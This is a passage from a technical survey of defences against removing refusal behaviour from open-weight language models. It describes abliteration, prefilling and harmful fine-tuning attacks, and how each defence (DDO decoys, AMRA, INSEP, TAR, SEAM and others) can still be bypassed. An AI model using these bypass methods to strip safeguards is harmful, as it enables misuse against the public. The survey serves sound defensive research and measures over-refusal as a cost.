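Kuo and colleagues tested ART against an attack that tries many single-layer edits and succeeds on a request if any one of them produces a harmful reply. ART reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to 49% on Gemma-3-1B and from 99% to 65% on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a prefilled opening raised the rate on the retrained Gemma model to 67%. That model also refused 11% of ordinary harmless instructions, up from none before retraining.

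ART alone did not protect against fine-tuning on harmful examples, which succeeded about 77% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B with or without it. Kuo and colleagues also added ART to a model that already had TAR, a defence against fine-tuning attacks. With both defences, fine-tuning succeeded 43% of the time and abliteration 67%. A developer can therefore combine the two defences, but an attacker who can try many edits still succeeds on most requests.

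### General safety methods

Researchers often compare these defences with methods that have a broader purpose, such as circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting. This training diverts the internal activity that leads to harmful output, so that a model which begins a harmful answer cannot complete it. Xie and colleagues found that such models tend to produce gibberish instead of harmful answers, which may prevent misuse but gives an ordinary user no explanation.

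Xie and colleagues found that removing a freshly estimated direction had a success rate of only 1.2% against circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B, but 39.5% on Gemma-7B and 66.0% on Llama-2-7B. They also report that circuit breakers cut Llama-3-8B's score on a mathematics test from 75.4 to 42.8. The 42.8 figure is doubtful because the mathematics and general knowledge scores they give for Llama-3 with circuit breakers are identical to those for Mistral-7B, so one pair is probably a copying error.

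RepBend, short for representation bending, is closely related to circuit breakers. It trains the model's internal activations to move away from the original model's on unsafe text and to stay close to them on safe text. Both methods aim to disrupt harmful answers directly, and neither trains the model with its refusal direction removed.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for a small change to the model's internal activity that would cause bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite it. ReFAT skips that search by assuming that the most damaging change is the loss of the refusal direction. LAT offers little protection against that loss. On Llama-3-8B, Yu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 45.0% with LAT and 53.3% without it, while Xie and colleagues measured 91.0% and 92.5%, respectively.

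### Robustness to one estimate of the direction

Brugere and colleagues argue that ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART share a weakness. All three train the model to keep refusing after an estimated direction is removed, but they leave its activity on harmful and harmless requests easy to tell apart. An attacker can therefore estimate a new direction using different prompts, another layer or another token. Brugere and colleagues have an interest in this criticism because they propose a competing defence, but results from Xie and colleagues partly support their argument.

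Xie and colleagues varied how often DeepRefusal removes the refusal direction during training, then attacked Llama-3-8B in two ways. One attack removed the direction found in the original model, which was also the source of the direction used in training. The other removed a direction re-estimated on the retrained model.

| Chance that each switch is on | Attack success, original direction | Attack success, re-estimated direction | Over-refusal |
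|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At a removal rate of 0.3, the model had mostly learned to refuse without the old direction, but ablating a newly estimated direction still removed refusal in nearly three-quarters of cases. Testing only the old direction would have made this defence look strong. More frequent removal closed the gap on Llama-3-8B but increased over-refusal. The gap remained on Llama-2-7B, where, at the recommended setting, attacks using the original direction never succeeded but those using a re-estimated one succeeded 36.9% of the time.

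Circuit breakers showed the opposite pattern on Llama-3-8B. Attacks using the re-estimated direction succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 48.0% for attacks using the original model's direction. The training apparently spoiled the new estimate but left much of the old mechanism in place. An attacker can try both directions whenever the undefended model is also public, so a fair test of a defence has to include both.

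DeepRefusal sometimes gave broader protection. Xie and colleagues attacked the retrained Llama-3-8B with three other kinds of direction, two of them based on Wollschläger and colleagues' work on refusal cones. None of these attacks succeeded more than 1.3% of the time. However, the wider test covered only this model, and DeepRefusal had done worst on a different one.

The choice of direction during training also matters, but the evidence on it conflicts. Xie and colleagues followed Yu and colleagues in recomputing the direction during training, but removing a re-estimated direction still succeeded 75.8% of the time on Llama-3-8B, and 77.4% with a separate direction for each layer. They found that recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. ReFAT also recomputes its directions for every layer, yet it worked well in its developers' tests. The two teams used different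 data and training settings, so ReFAT's success may depend on details that are hard to reproduce. In a later comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, Brugere and colleagues found that ReFAT reduced the average harm score after abliteration only from 0.80 to 0.73.

The examples used to estimate the refusal direction can also limit a defence. Yu and colleagues found that some jailbreaks still worked on their ReFAT-trained Llama-3 by getting it to respond in Italian or heavy slang. ReFAT had estimated its directions from a narrower range of language, and they suggest using more varied instructions.

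### Whether refusal spreads or moves

Ideally, training would spread refusal over so many directions that nobody could remove it without wrecking the model, but some methods do not have this effect. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that latent adversarial training (LAT) concentrated the refusal signal in Llama-2-7B-Chat, although they had expected its disturbances to scatter the signal. In the LAT-trained model, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in how activity differed between harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the ordinary model.

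When Abbas and colleagues removed each model's own refusal direction, the LAT version still refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the ordinary version 20.4%. The margins of error overlap, so LAT may not have weakened the model's resistance, but it clearly did not help. A third version, trained with disturbances to the model's input instead of its inner layers, still refused 38.1%. The direction taken from the LAT model was also the most effective against all three versions. Training a model with LAT could therefore give attackers a more effective direction to use against related models trained without it.

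LAT did not move refusal between layers, since the same middle layer remained the best place to attack in every version. But Young cites a 2026 study by Lan and colleagues in which adversarial safety fine-tuning, which trains a model to refuse prompts designed to defeat it, moved the refusal signal of a 7-billion-parameter model to an earlier layer. The signal still occupied only a few dimensions.

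Moving refusal to a different layer would defeat an attacker who always edits the same layer, but it offers much less protection against tools that search for the best layer automatically. It can also mislead a developer who tests the retrained model only at the original layer, because refusal will seem robust there.

Extended-refusal training gave more hopeful results. Abliteration made the retrained models less coherent and two of the three clearly less capable, as one would expect if refusal had spread into the rest of the model. This also agrees with Labunets's finding about varied openings. But Abu Shairah and colleagues did not count the directions that refusal occupied after training, and Labunets studied only one small model.

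An optimisation-based edit never estimates a refusal direction, so it may remove even a refusal signal that occupies many directions. The original tests of extended refusal, ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART did not include this kind of edit. Young recommends also testing defences built around the refusal direction against such edits.

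## Hiding or falsifying the signal that weight editing measures

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART prepare a model for the loss of its refusal direction. Four methods from 2026 are meant instead to keep the attacker from finding that direction. If the attacker's difference of means points the wrong way, the edit may remove something that refusal does not depend on.

The model relies on the signal that the attacker measures, so deleting that signal to hide it would also remove refusal, which is the attacker's goal. AMRA therefore moves the signal, and DDO adds a larger false one beside it. Bait-and-Recover corrupts the signal in one layer and repairs it in the next, while INSEP retrains the model so that refusal no longer depends on the direction an attacker would measure.

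### Replacing the signal with random aliases

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, introduced AMRA, which takes its name from the paper's title. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. Each part begins with weight matrices that read from the residual stream and ends with one that writes to it. AMRA edits the writing matrices to disguise the refusal signal, then edits the reading matrices so that the model still responds to it:

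1. Remove the refusal direction at one layer at a time, and select the layers where this makes the model answer harmful requests.
2. In those layers, find the main directions in which the writing matrices' outputs differ between harmful and harmless requests.
3. Change each writing matrix so that it produces a random vector, called an alias, in place of activity along those directions.
4. Run the same requests through the original and altered models, and correct the later reading matrices so that their outputs match the original ones as closely as possible.

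Suppose that step 2 finds a single direction *r*, of length one, and that *a* is its alias. Step 3 then turns a matrix's output *y* into

*y*′ = *y* − (*r* · *y*) *r* + (*r* · *y*) *a*

The first two terms are the projection that abliteration itself uses. The third puts the same amount of activity back along the alias.

Truong tested AMRA on two models using a refusal score, on which higher numbers mean more refusal. Llama-3-8B scored about 10 before any attack. After abliteration, it scored 5.69 without AMRA and 7.85 with it. Gemma-2-9B scored about 7 before the attack. After abliteration, it scored −16.01 without AMRA and −1.31 with it. AMRA reduced the drop in both models, but abliteration still removed much of Gemma's refusal.

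The edit also reduced Gemma-2-9B's test scores more than Llama-3-8B's. Llama lost 1.4 percentage points on a mathematics test and less than half a point on general knowledge. Gemma fell from 56.2% to 33.6% in mathematics and lost almost five points on general knowledge. Truong attributes Gemma's larger losses to its larger edit, which was selected by an automatic search and replaced four directions in each writing matrix instead of one.

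It is hard to estimate the risk of misuse from these results. Truong also reports how often the models gave harmful answers, but the rate is at most 2% even without a defence, so it was evidently measured before abliteration. Truong did not test the aliases and the reading corrections separately. In the only test of the method's parts, Truong varied the size of the aliases and the choice of layer, and measured how far each edit disturbed the residual stream.

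The formula also suggests a weakness, which is that an attacker who measures the protected model may find the alias. If harmful requests average 5 along *r* and harmless ones average 1, the edit turns that gap of 4 into an equal gap along *a*. Truong's test repeated the measurement on the protected models, which may explain why the protection was only partial.

Truong used only one attack and acknowledges that repeated searches or nonlinear methods might get past the aliases. AMRA hides the refusal signal but does not strengthen it, and it is useless if the unprotected weights are already public.

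### Planting decoy neurons

Muhamed and colleagues' method, decoy direction optimization (DDO), leaves the real refusal signal in place and uses neurons, the small units that make up the feed-forward part of a layer, to add a larger false one. In the models they studied, each neuron compares the incoming activity with two input vectors, which gives two numbers. It passes one number through a function that suppresses negative values, then multiplies the result by the other number. The neuron scales an output vector by this product and adds it to the residual stream.

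DDO takes over a few neurons whose output vectors are short, since the model should miss them least. In the basic version it takes one neuron in each protected layer. It points both of the neuron's input vectors along the refusal direction, and its output vector along a decoy direction *u* at right angles to refusal. If *x* is the activity along the refusal direction, the neuron adds

*s* *β* *x*² *σ*(*βx*) *u*

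to the residual stream. Here *σ* is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the numbers *s* and *β* control the size of the decoy and how sharply it switches on. With both set to 1, the neuron adds 0.5 units of decoy when *x* is −2, 3.5 units when *x* is 2, and 15.7 units when *x* is 4. Harmful requests produce larger values of *x*, so they receive far more of the decoy than harmless ones do. The attacker's subtraction then gives a direction that consists mostly of decoy.

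The squared term is important. Muhamed and colleagues also tried linear edits, which change the activity in fixed proportion. Attacks succeeded 92% of the time against an edit that added a decoy in proportion to *x*, and 68% of the time against one that rotated the refusal direction to a new position, compared with about 80% without any defence. When an edit is linear, the attacker's estimate moves with the signal. AMRA's change to the writing matrices is also linear, although Muhamed and colleagues did not test AMRA.

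The method then adjusts the decoy directions by gradient descent, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and leaving the rest of the model fixed. Two of the objective's four parts preserve behaviour by keeping refusals likely on harmful requests and answers to harmless ones close to the original model's. A third simulates the attack by estimating a refusal direction on the protected model and removing it, then penalises any change in the model's outputs.

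The last part makes a reply to a harmful request more likely to start with a refusing word than an agreeing one. Without it, optimisation produced a model that began with "Sure, I'd be happy to" and switched to a refusal mid-sentence, which is risky for the same reason that prefilling works.

On six models from different families, standard direction removal had an average success rate of 66.5% to 90.7% without DDO and 0% to 8.0% with it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate fell from 85.1% to 1.8%. The rate was also below 10% on each of seven other protected models, which had 7 to 24 billion parameters. The protected Llama-3 scored 1.3 points lower on general knowledge. It fully answered 91.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 94.8%, and removing a separate over-refusal direction raised this to 99.2%.

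A low attack success rate did not always mean that the model was refusing. Before any attack, phrase-matching found refusals in 58% of the original Mistral-7B's replies to harmful requests, but in 18% of the protected version's. In a separate test, judges found that the protected version answered 5.7% of harmful requests, down from 40.6%. Many of its replies therefore seem to have been neither recognisable refusals nor harmful answers, and could be evasions or refusals in unusual wording.

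The position of the decoys also matters. Muhamed and colleagues removed the refusal direction from one layer at a time to find where each model's refusal was vulnerable. When they planted decoys in those layers in Gemma-2-9B, its refusal rate fell from 93% to 68% without any attack. Planting them in earlier layers left the rate at 93%. The defender must also choose between overwriting a neuron and adding the decoy to its existing weights. Overwriting gave a stronger decoy on some models but made Gemma-2-9B incoherent. Muhamed and colleagues tried each option 15 times per model, at two minutes a run, so tuning the defence for one of their main models took about an hour.

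### How strong the decoys must be

Muhamed and colleagues also prove a limit on how closely the attacker's estimate can match the real refusal signal. They define the contrast as a table in which each column records how the model's activity on one harmful request differs from its activity on a harmless one. The contrast can be broken down into modes, which are perpendicular directions ranked by strength, or how much of the contrast lies along each. A simple attack removes one direction, while a higher-rank edit removes the *k* strongest at once.

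The overlap between the removed directions and refusal is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they share a direction. The bound is

overlap ≤ *R* / (*D*ₖ − *T*)

*R* is the refusal signal left in the contrast, *D*ₖ is the strength of the *k*th strongest decoy mode, and *T* is the total residual, everything in the contrast apart from the decoys. The decoys are perpendicular to refusal, so any refusal signal must come from the residual, which gives the numerator. The residual may also partly cancel a decoy mode, by at most *T*, which gives the denominator. The bound holds only if *D*ₖ is greater than *T*.

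Strengthening one decoy mode leaves less of the decoy budget for the others. Suppose the refusal signal is 1, the total residual is 2 and the decoy budget is 12, meaning that the squares of all the strengths can add up to at most 12², or 144. The table shows what happens when the defender divides the budget equally among the decoy modes and the attacker removes as many directions as there are modes.

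| Decoy modes | Strength of each | Bound on overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 / (12 − 2) = 0.1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 / (6 − 2) = 0.25 |
| 16 | 3 | 1 / (3 − 2) = 1 |

The overlap can never exceed 1, so a bound of 1 guarantees nothing. A single strong decoy protects best against an attacker who removes one direction, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who removes two, because the second decoy mode has no strength.

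The proof assumes that the decoys are perpendicular to every refusal direction, but DDO makes them perpendicular to only one estimated direction per layer. If refusal occupies several dimensions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, some decoys may overlap with it.

More importantly, the bound limits which direction the attacker chooses, but it does not prove that refusal survives when the attacker removes that direction. Suppose the average harmful request differs from the average harmless one by 1 along the refusal direction and by 10 along a decoy. The attacker's estimated direction then has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction. But the average difference lies exactly along the estimated direction, so projecting that direction out at that layer removes the whole difference, including the 1 along the refusal direction. Refusal can then survive only through something the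 averages don't capture, such as variation between requests or what later layers do.

To link overlap to behaviour, Muhamed and colleagues explicitly assume, without proof, that harmful compliance rises at most in proportion to the overlap. Their experiments also suggest that making decoy directions perpendicular to the refusal direction is not enough to prevent attacks. With only random decoys, which are also perpendicular, attacks on Llama-3 still succeeded 72.3% of the time.

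### Testing the parts of DDO

The table shows the average success rate of standard direction removal on Llama-3-8B-Instruct when Muhamed and colleagues left out or changed one part of the method.

| Version of DDO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 85.1% |
| Random decoy directions, not optimised | 72.3% |
| No simulated attack during optimisation | 43.2% |
| No control on the first word | 41.8% |
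| No term preserving harmless answers | 22.4% |
| Decoys added to neurons instead of overwriting them | 16.5% |
| Neurons chosen at random | 15.3% |
| Complete method | 1.8% |

Much of the protection comes from optimising the decoys against a simulated attack, so the defence may do worse against other kinds of attack.

Collecting more data does not help the attacker much. Muhamed and colleagues gave the attack between 32 and 1,024 requests of each kind, and its success rate stayed between 6% and 12% with no upward trend. The decoys therefore bias the measurement, and more data does not average out this bias as it would random noise. Attempts to find the decoy neurons and switch them off brought attack success to at most 17%, compared with 80% for the undefended model.

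The attack works much better when it removes more directions. It succeeded 4% of the time with one direction, 29% with eight, 39% with 16 and 79% with 32, almost as often as with no defence. The bound predicts this weakness, because every decoy neuron in the basic version of DDO responds to the same quantity. The decoys therefore rise and fall together and form a single strong mode, however many neurons there are.

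To create more modes, Muhamed and colleagues gave groups of neurons slightly different input vectors. With one decoy neuron per layer, the strongest mode was 934 times as strong as the second. With four neurons and varied inputs, the ratio fell to 15. The strongest of the four largest modes still held more than 99% of their combined squared strength, far from the equal division in the worked example.

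Going from one group to four raised the success rate of single-direction removal from 10% to 27%, as the theory predicts, and lowered that of 16-direction removal from 5% to 2%. In the other experiment, however, 16-direction removal succeeded 39% of the time against the one-group version. This 34-point difference between experiments is much larger than the 3-point improvement, so the results do not establish that spreading the decoys helps against higher-rank edits.

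### Corrupting one layer and repairing the next

DDO leaves its false signal in the residual stream, and the rest of the model has to work despite it. *Bait-and-Recover* describes a defence that uses adapters, which are small trained additions to a weight matrix, in pairs of neighbouring layers. A bait adapter in one layer distorts the activity that an attacker would record there, and recovery adapters in the next layer undo the distortion.

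The bait begins with two functions. One detects signs of a harmful request and writes against the refusal direction, cancelling part of the signal. The other writes a tag at right angles to the refusal direction, which the next layer uses as a cue to restore the signal. Suppose a harmful request normally produces an activation of 5 along the refusal direction and the bait adds −3. An attacker who reads the residual stream at that point finds 2. The next layer adds 3 back, so the rest of the model receives roughly the activation it would have had without the bait.

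Training adjusts the adapters towards three goals. The activity at the bait should make harmful and harmless requests hard to tell apart, the activity after the repair should match the original model's, and the bait should change the residual stream by at least a fifth of its length. The first two goals conflict, because a perfect repair is easiest when there is no bait. To keep training from erasing the bait, the method lets errors in the repair change only the recovery adapters, while the other two goals change only the bait.

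An attacker might measure the activity only after a repair. To prevent this, the method uses two rounds of training. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the first round puts baits in the odd-numbered layers from 15 to 33, with repairs in the layers that follow. Once these adapters are merged into the weights, the second round puts baits in the even-numbered layers from 14 to 34. The result is an ordinary model file that needs no special software.

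*Bait-and-Recover* measured the effect in Qwen3-4B with a ratio that compares the gap between average activity on harmful and harmless requests with the spread within each group. In each round of training, the ratio fell by about 25% to 46% at the baited layers and by 3% to 17% after the repair. The adapters therefore worked as intended, but most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests remained at the baited layers. The defence probably works partly by turning the measured direction and partly by weakening the signal.

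The main test ran Heretic's default search, which tries many edits, and took the lowest refusal rate among those that kept the change in the model's ordinary behaviour within a set limit. This is the right figure to use because an attacker will keep only the best edit. The table's strict limit is a KL divergence of 0.10 on harmless requests, and its loose limit is 1.0.

| Model | Strict limit, no defence | Strict limit, defended | Loose limit, no defence | Loose limit, defended |
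|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 46% | 78% | 5% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11% | 60% | 8% | 33% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 5% | 67% | 2% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 82% | 0% | 59% |
| Average | 16.25% | 71.75% | 3.75% | 54.00% |

Every model resisted editing better under the strict limit, but an attacker who accepts more damage to the model can remove more of its refusals. Under the loose limit, the most effective edit left the defended Qwen3-8B refusing only a third of harmful requests.

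In a few settings, the defence made the models more vulnerable. With an even stricter limit of 0.05, Heretic hardly affected the original Qwen3-4B, which still refused 97% of harmful requests, but it brought the defended version down to 78%. Something similar happened on both Qwen models when the search used a separate direction for each layer instead of one direction for all layers. An attacker who is free to choose settings gains nothing from this, because other settings worked better on the undefended models, but it shows that the adapters can make an attack work with settings that previously had little effect.

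Overall, attacking the defended models with one direction throughout worked better than using separate directions. The average refusal rate was 72.00% after the single-direction attack and 83.25% after the other. *Bait-and-Recover* identifies vulnerability to the single-direction attack as the main remaining weakness.

Ordinary performance suffered little. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by less than a quarter of a point on all four models. The clearest loss was in following instructions, where Gemma-3-1B dropped 3.9 points.

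*Bait-and-Recover* does not test versions without the tag, the repair or the rule that separates the training goals, so it is unclear how much each contributes. It also covers only attacks that use the difference of means, a limit stated in the paper. An attacker could estimate the direction with a different kind of average, or with a method that accounts for the spread of the data. Like AMRA, the defence makes one common measurement less reliable but does not stop the model from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones internally.

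### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

INSEP, the method of Brugere and colleagues, tries to remove the difference that the attacker measures, without removing refusal. Its central quantity is separability. To calculate it, take the activity of each request along the estimated refusal direction, then compute

*d* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² / (*v*₁ + *v*₂)

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the averages for harmful and harmless requests, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances, which measure how widely each group is spread.

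Suppose harmful requests average 6, harmless ones average 2, and both groups have a variance of 1. The separability is (6 − 2)² / (1 + 1) = 8, and the groups barely overlap. If training moves the harmful average to 3, the separability falls to 1² / 2 = 0.5. Training could also reach 0.5 by keeping the original averages and raising both variances to 16. Shrinking all the activity would not lower the separability, because dividing every value by ten divides both the numerator and the denominator by 100.

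When the groups overlap, activity along this direction is a poor indicator of whether a request is harmful. If the model still refuses the right requests, it must be using some other signal, which should remain after the attacker projects the direction out. This addresses the problem in the decoy example, where removing the estimated direction also removed the refusal signal.

### Choosing the hardest requests

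A low average separability is not enough. Most harmful requests might overlap with harmless ones while a minority still stand apart, and an attacker who happened to use that minority could get a clean estimate. INSEP therefore includes a simulated adversary that looks for such requests at each training step:

1. Draw 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests at random and record the model's activity on them.
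2. Find the axis along which the harmful requests lie furthest from the average harmless one, relative to the spread.
3. Select the 64 requests of each kind that are most separable along that axis.
4. Estimate a new refusal direction from the selected requests, and calculate the separability along it at each layer.
5. Adjust the model to reduce separability, with the option of concentrating on the layers where it is highest.

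The adversary has to choose a direction before it selects any requests. The activity has thousands of dimensions and the batch has only a few hundred requests, so for almost any selection, some direction will separate it perfectly from the rest by chance.

Step 3 is feasible because, once the requests are sorted along the axis, the best selection from each group is always an unbroken run. Each group of 128 requests has only 65 runs of 64, so there are 65 × 65 = 4,225 combinations to check. Without the sorting, there would be about 10³⁷ ways to choose 64 requests from each group.

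Brugere and colleagues found that this exact selection was only slightly better than a simpler version that chooses harmful requests greedily and harmless ones at random. They suggest that the random choice may help by exposing the model to a wider range of requests during training. If so, finding the worst selection matters less than repeatedly searching for bad ones as the model changes.

The variety of training requests also matters, because the method can reduce separability only for the kinds of request it has seen. Brugere and colleagues expanded a basic collection of 1,627 harmful requests to 5,056 by paraphrasing them and translating them into another language and back, keeping only versions that had the same meaning and were still harmful. Their search for good training settings favoured the larger collection across the models they studied.

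### Keeping refusal while removing the difference

Left to itself, training could minimise separability by making the model treat every request alike. INSEP prevents this by minimising a sum of four terms:

*L* = *λ*₁ *d*/*d*₀ + *λ*₂ *R* + *λ*₃ *C* + *λ*₄ *P*

The first term is the current separability *d* divided by its value *d*₀ before training. *R* is low when the model still gives the original model's refusals to harmful requests, and *C* is low when it still gives the original answers to harmless ones. *P* is low when the model still refuses under prefilling. The *λ*s set the weight of each term.

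The examples for *R* and *C* leave out cases where the original model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. This keeps INSEP from reinforcing those mistakes, but it also means the method is not designed to make a model refuse more kinds of request than before.

These terms distinguish INSEP from concept erasure, an older group of techniques for removing information from a model's internal activity. One technique repeatedly trains a simple classifier to detect a concept, such as a person's gender, and removes whatever the classifier used. Another, LEACE, makes the smallest change to the activity that guarantees no linear classifier (one that decides from a weighted sum of the activity) can detect the concept.

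Brugere and colleagues argue that erasing the information behind refusal would erase refusal too. INSEP reduces only the difference between harmful and harmless requests along the direction that an attacker would estimate, and requires the model to keep behaving as if that difference were still there. This is possible because two groups can have the same average and still be distinguishable. Suppose half of the harmful requests had an activity of 5 along some direction, the other half had −5, and harmless requests stayed near 0. The averages would be about equal, but a nonlinear part of the model could still identify the harmful requests by the size of the activity, regardless of sign.

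### Results and limits of INSEP

On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP reduced the average harm score after standard abliteration from 0.80 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. It reduced the score after Heretic from 0.85 to 0.17. Prefilling was less effective even without a defence, and INSEP reduced its score from 0.10 to 0.02. Over-refusal rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, and general knowledge did not change. INSEP also had the best average result in the team's own comparison of seven defences on eight models.

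Heretic was the most effective of the five attacks against the protected Qwen2.5-7B. It searches jointly over the layer, the strength of the edit and the number of directions, so it has more ways to find what remains of the signal than an attack with a fixed procedure.

Brugere and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. INSEP reduces separability along one direction at each step, and relies on repeated steps to deal with refusal that occupies several directions. They think reducing several at once should be possible but have not tried it. Their main attacks also estimated the refusal direction from requests that largely overlap with INSEP's training data. They say the protection held against an attacker with entirely separate data, but they did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the protected model.

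INSEP was not tested against an optimisation-based edit, and its protection may not carry over to one. Future attackers might also look for the nonlinear structure that INSEP leaves behind.

Making the signal harder to measure does little against an attacker who fine-tunes the model, because fine-tuning doesn't require measuring the signal. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without it.

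## Making models resist harmful fine-tuning

Defences that hide the refusal signal leave a model open to fine-tuning, so other methods target the training itself. A fine-tuning attack repeats one small step many times:

*θ* ← *θ* − *η* *g*

Here *θ* stands for all the model's weights. Each step moves the weights against the gradient *g* to lower the model's error on the attacker's harmful examples, and the learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. An attack can succeed with very little data. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites one that broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20.

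### Why resisting one attack does not mean resisting the other

A direction-based edit changes the weights in a single step, and ART and similar defences train the model to stay safe after that edit. A fine-tuning attack changes the weights gradually, following the gradient of the training loss from the released weights. It doesn't have to pass through the edited weights, and ART does little to change the gradient it follows. This probably explains why fine-tuning worked equally well with and without ART.

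Defences against fine-tuning can leave a model open to direct weight edits such as abliteration. These defences change the gradients that fine-tuning follows, or what the model becomes as it follows them, but a direct edit doesn't use those gradients. On Llama-3.1-8B, Kuo and colleagues found that the defence TAR cut the success rate of fine-tuning from 76.6% to 50.4%, while abliteration still succeeded 83% of the time.

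Kuo and colleagues also question the assumption behind these defences that attackers fine-tune a model to teach it something harmful. Safety training leaves the knowledge from pretraining in place, so even a model that is hard to teach can reveal that knowledge once it stops refusing.

### Representation noising

Representation noising (RepNoise), an early defence from 2024, trains a model until its internal activity on harmful questions and answers resembles random noise at every layer (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*). This is meant to remove the harmful information so that fine-tuning cannot restore it. RepNoise's developers reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that a high learning rate could break the defence.

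Wang and colleagues suggest why a larger or more aggressive attack can overcome RepNoise. They compared a RepNoise model's gradients on batches of harmful and harmless text. The harmful gradients were scattered at random, as the method intends, but they still overlapped with the harmless ones. When an attack adds up gradients from many batches, the random part tends to cancel, leaving a usable direction for training.

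### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) puts fine-tuning attacks inside the defender's own training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, begin with a model that has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or a method that suppresses dangerous knowledge. They then repeat these steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
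2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy has become, and find the change to its weights that would make it safer.
3. Apply that change to the original model, along with a second change that preserves its ordinary abilities.

The method minimises

*L* = *λ*₁ E[*T*(attack(*θ*))] + *λ*₂ *K*(*θ*)

where attack(*θ*) is the model after a simulated attack and E is an average over different attacks. *T* is low when the attacked model is still safe. *K* is low when the unattacked model predicts harmless text well and its residual stream on that text stays close to what it was before the process began. The two *λ*s set the balance.

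Ordinary refusal training aims only to make the released weights safe. TAR also aims to keep the model safe after an attack changes those weights, so it should find starting weights that attacks cannot quickly make harmful. It adapts meta-learning, which usually looks for weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly, to find weights from which the model learns harmful tasks slowly. Like ART, it assumes that a change that helps the attacked copy will also help the original.

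The choice of *T* mattered. One version maximized the attacker's error, but the model learned to make the error explode during the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded the attacked copy for spreading its probability over many possible next tokens, which eventually blocked the simulated attack throughout. For refusal, they rewarded the attacked copy for assigning a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer.

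The results were much better for knowledge than for refusal. Tamirisa and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on biology as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. Random guessing would score 25%, and the undefended Llama-3-8B scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1%, rising only to 35.2% on average across 26 fine-tuning attacks. With earlier methods for suppressing knowledge, the score rose back above 60%. But TAR also lowered the model's score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

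In the refusal test, five fine-tuning attacks succeeded on average 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against the ordinary model. (These figures are from the paper's results table; its text gives 61.7% for TAR.) The score for conversation quality fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten. TAR's reputation for tamper resistance therefore comes mainly from suppressing knowledge, and the evidence that it protects refusal was weak from the start.

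Tamirisa and colleagues also found that TAR was less reliable against attacks that train only a small set of added weights, and against attacks using some learning rates that the simulated attacks had not covered. They suggest adding such attacks to the training, but this requires the defender to predict them.

### SEAM: making the attack damage the model

SEAM, a method by Wang and colleagues, lets an attacker train the model but is designed so that the training ruins the model. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Henderson and colleagues for "self-destructing" models.

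Let *g*ₐ be the gradient of the error on harmful answers and *g*ᵦ the gradient of the error on harmless ones. One step of a fine-tuning attack changes the weights by −*η* *g*ₐ. If the step is small, the error on harmless answers changes by about

−*η* (*g*ₐ · *g*ᵦ) = −*η* ‖*g*ₐ‖ ‖*g*ᵦ‖ cos(*g*ₐ, *g*ᵦ)

Suppose both gradients have length 2 and the learning rate is 0.01. If their cosine is 0.5, the step lowers the harmless error by 0.02, so the model improves at ordinary tasks while it learns harmful ones. If the cosine is −0.5, the step raises the harmless error by 0.02. Hundreds of such steps could leave the model useless.

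SEAM therefore includes the cosine in its loss:

*L* = −log E[*ℓ*(harmful answers)] + *α* E[*ℓ*(refusals)] + *β* cos(*g*ₐ, *g*ᵦ)

where *ℓ* is the model's error on an example, and *α* and *β* are weights. The last term turns the two gradients against each other. The first makes harmful answers less likely to begin with, so an attacker needs more steps to restore them and does more damage on the way. The middle term teaches the model to refuse.

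Wang and colleagues removed the terms one at a time to test them. Without the cosine term, attacks no longer reduced the model's general ability, so this term causes the self-destruction. Without the first term, the damage was smaller. Without the refusal term, the model performed close to chance before any attack.

Minimising the cosine exactly would require second derivatives, which record how each weight affects the gradient of every other weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers. SEAM avoids this by moving the weights slightly and measuring how the gradients change. Even so, the cosine term roughly tripled the training time.

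The table shows results on Llama-2-7B when the attacker used types of harmful requests that SEAM's training had left out. The attacks differ in learning rate, and ability is the average score on four general tests.

| Attack | Harmfulness, ordinary model | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, ordinary model | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 3.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% |
| 1 (weakest) | 27.1% | 11.7% | 51.9% | 49.7% |
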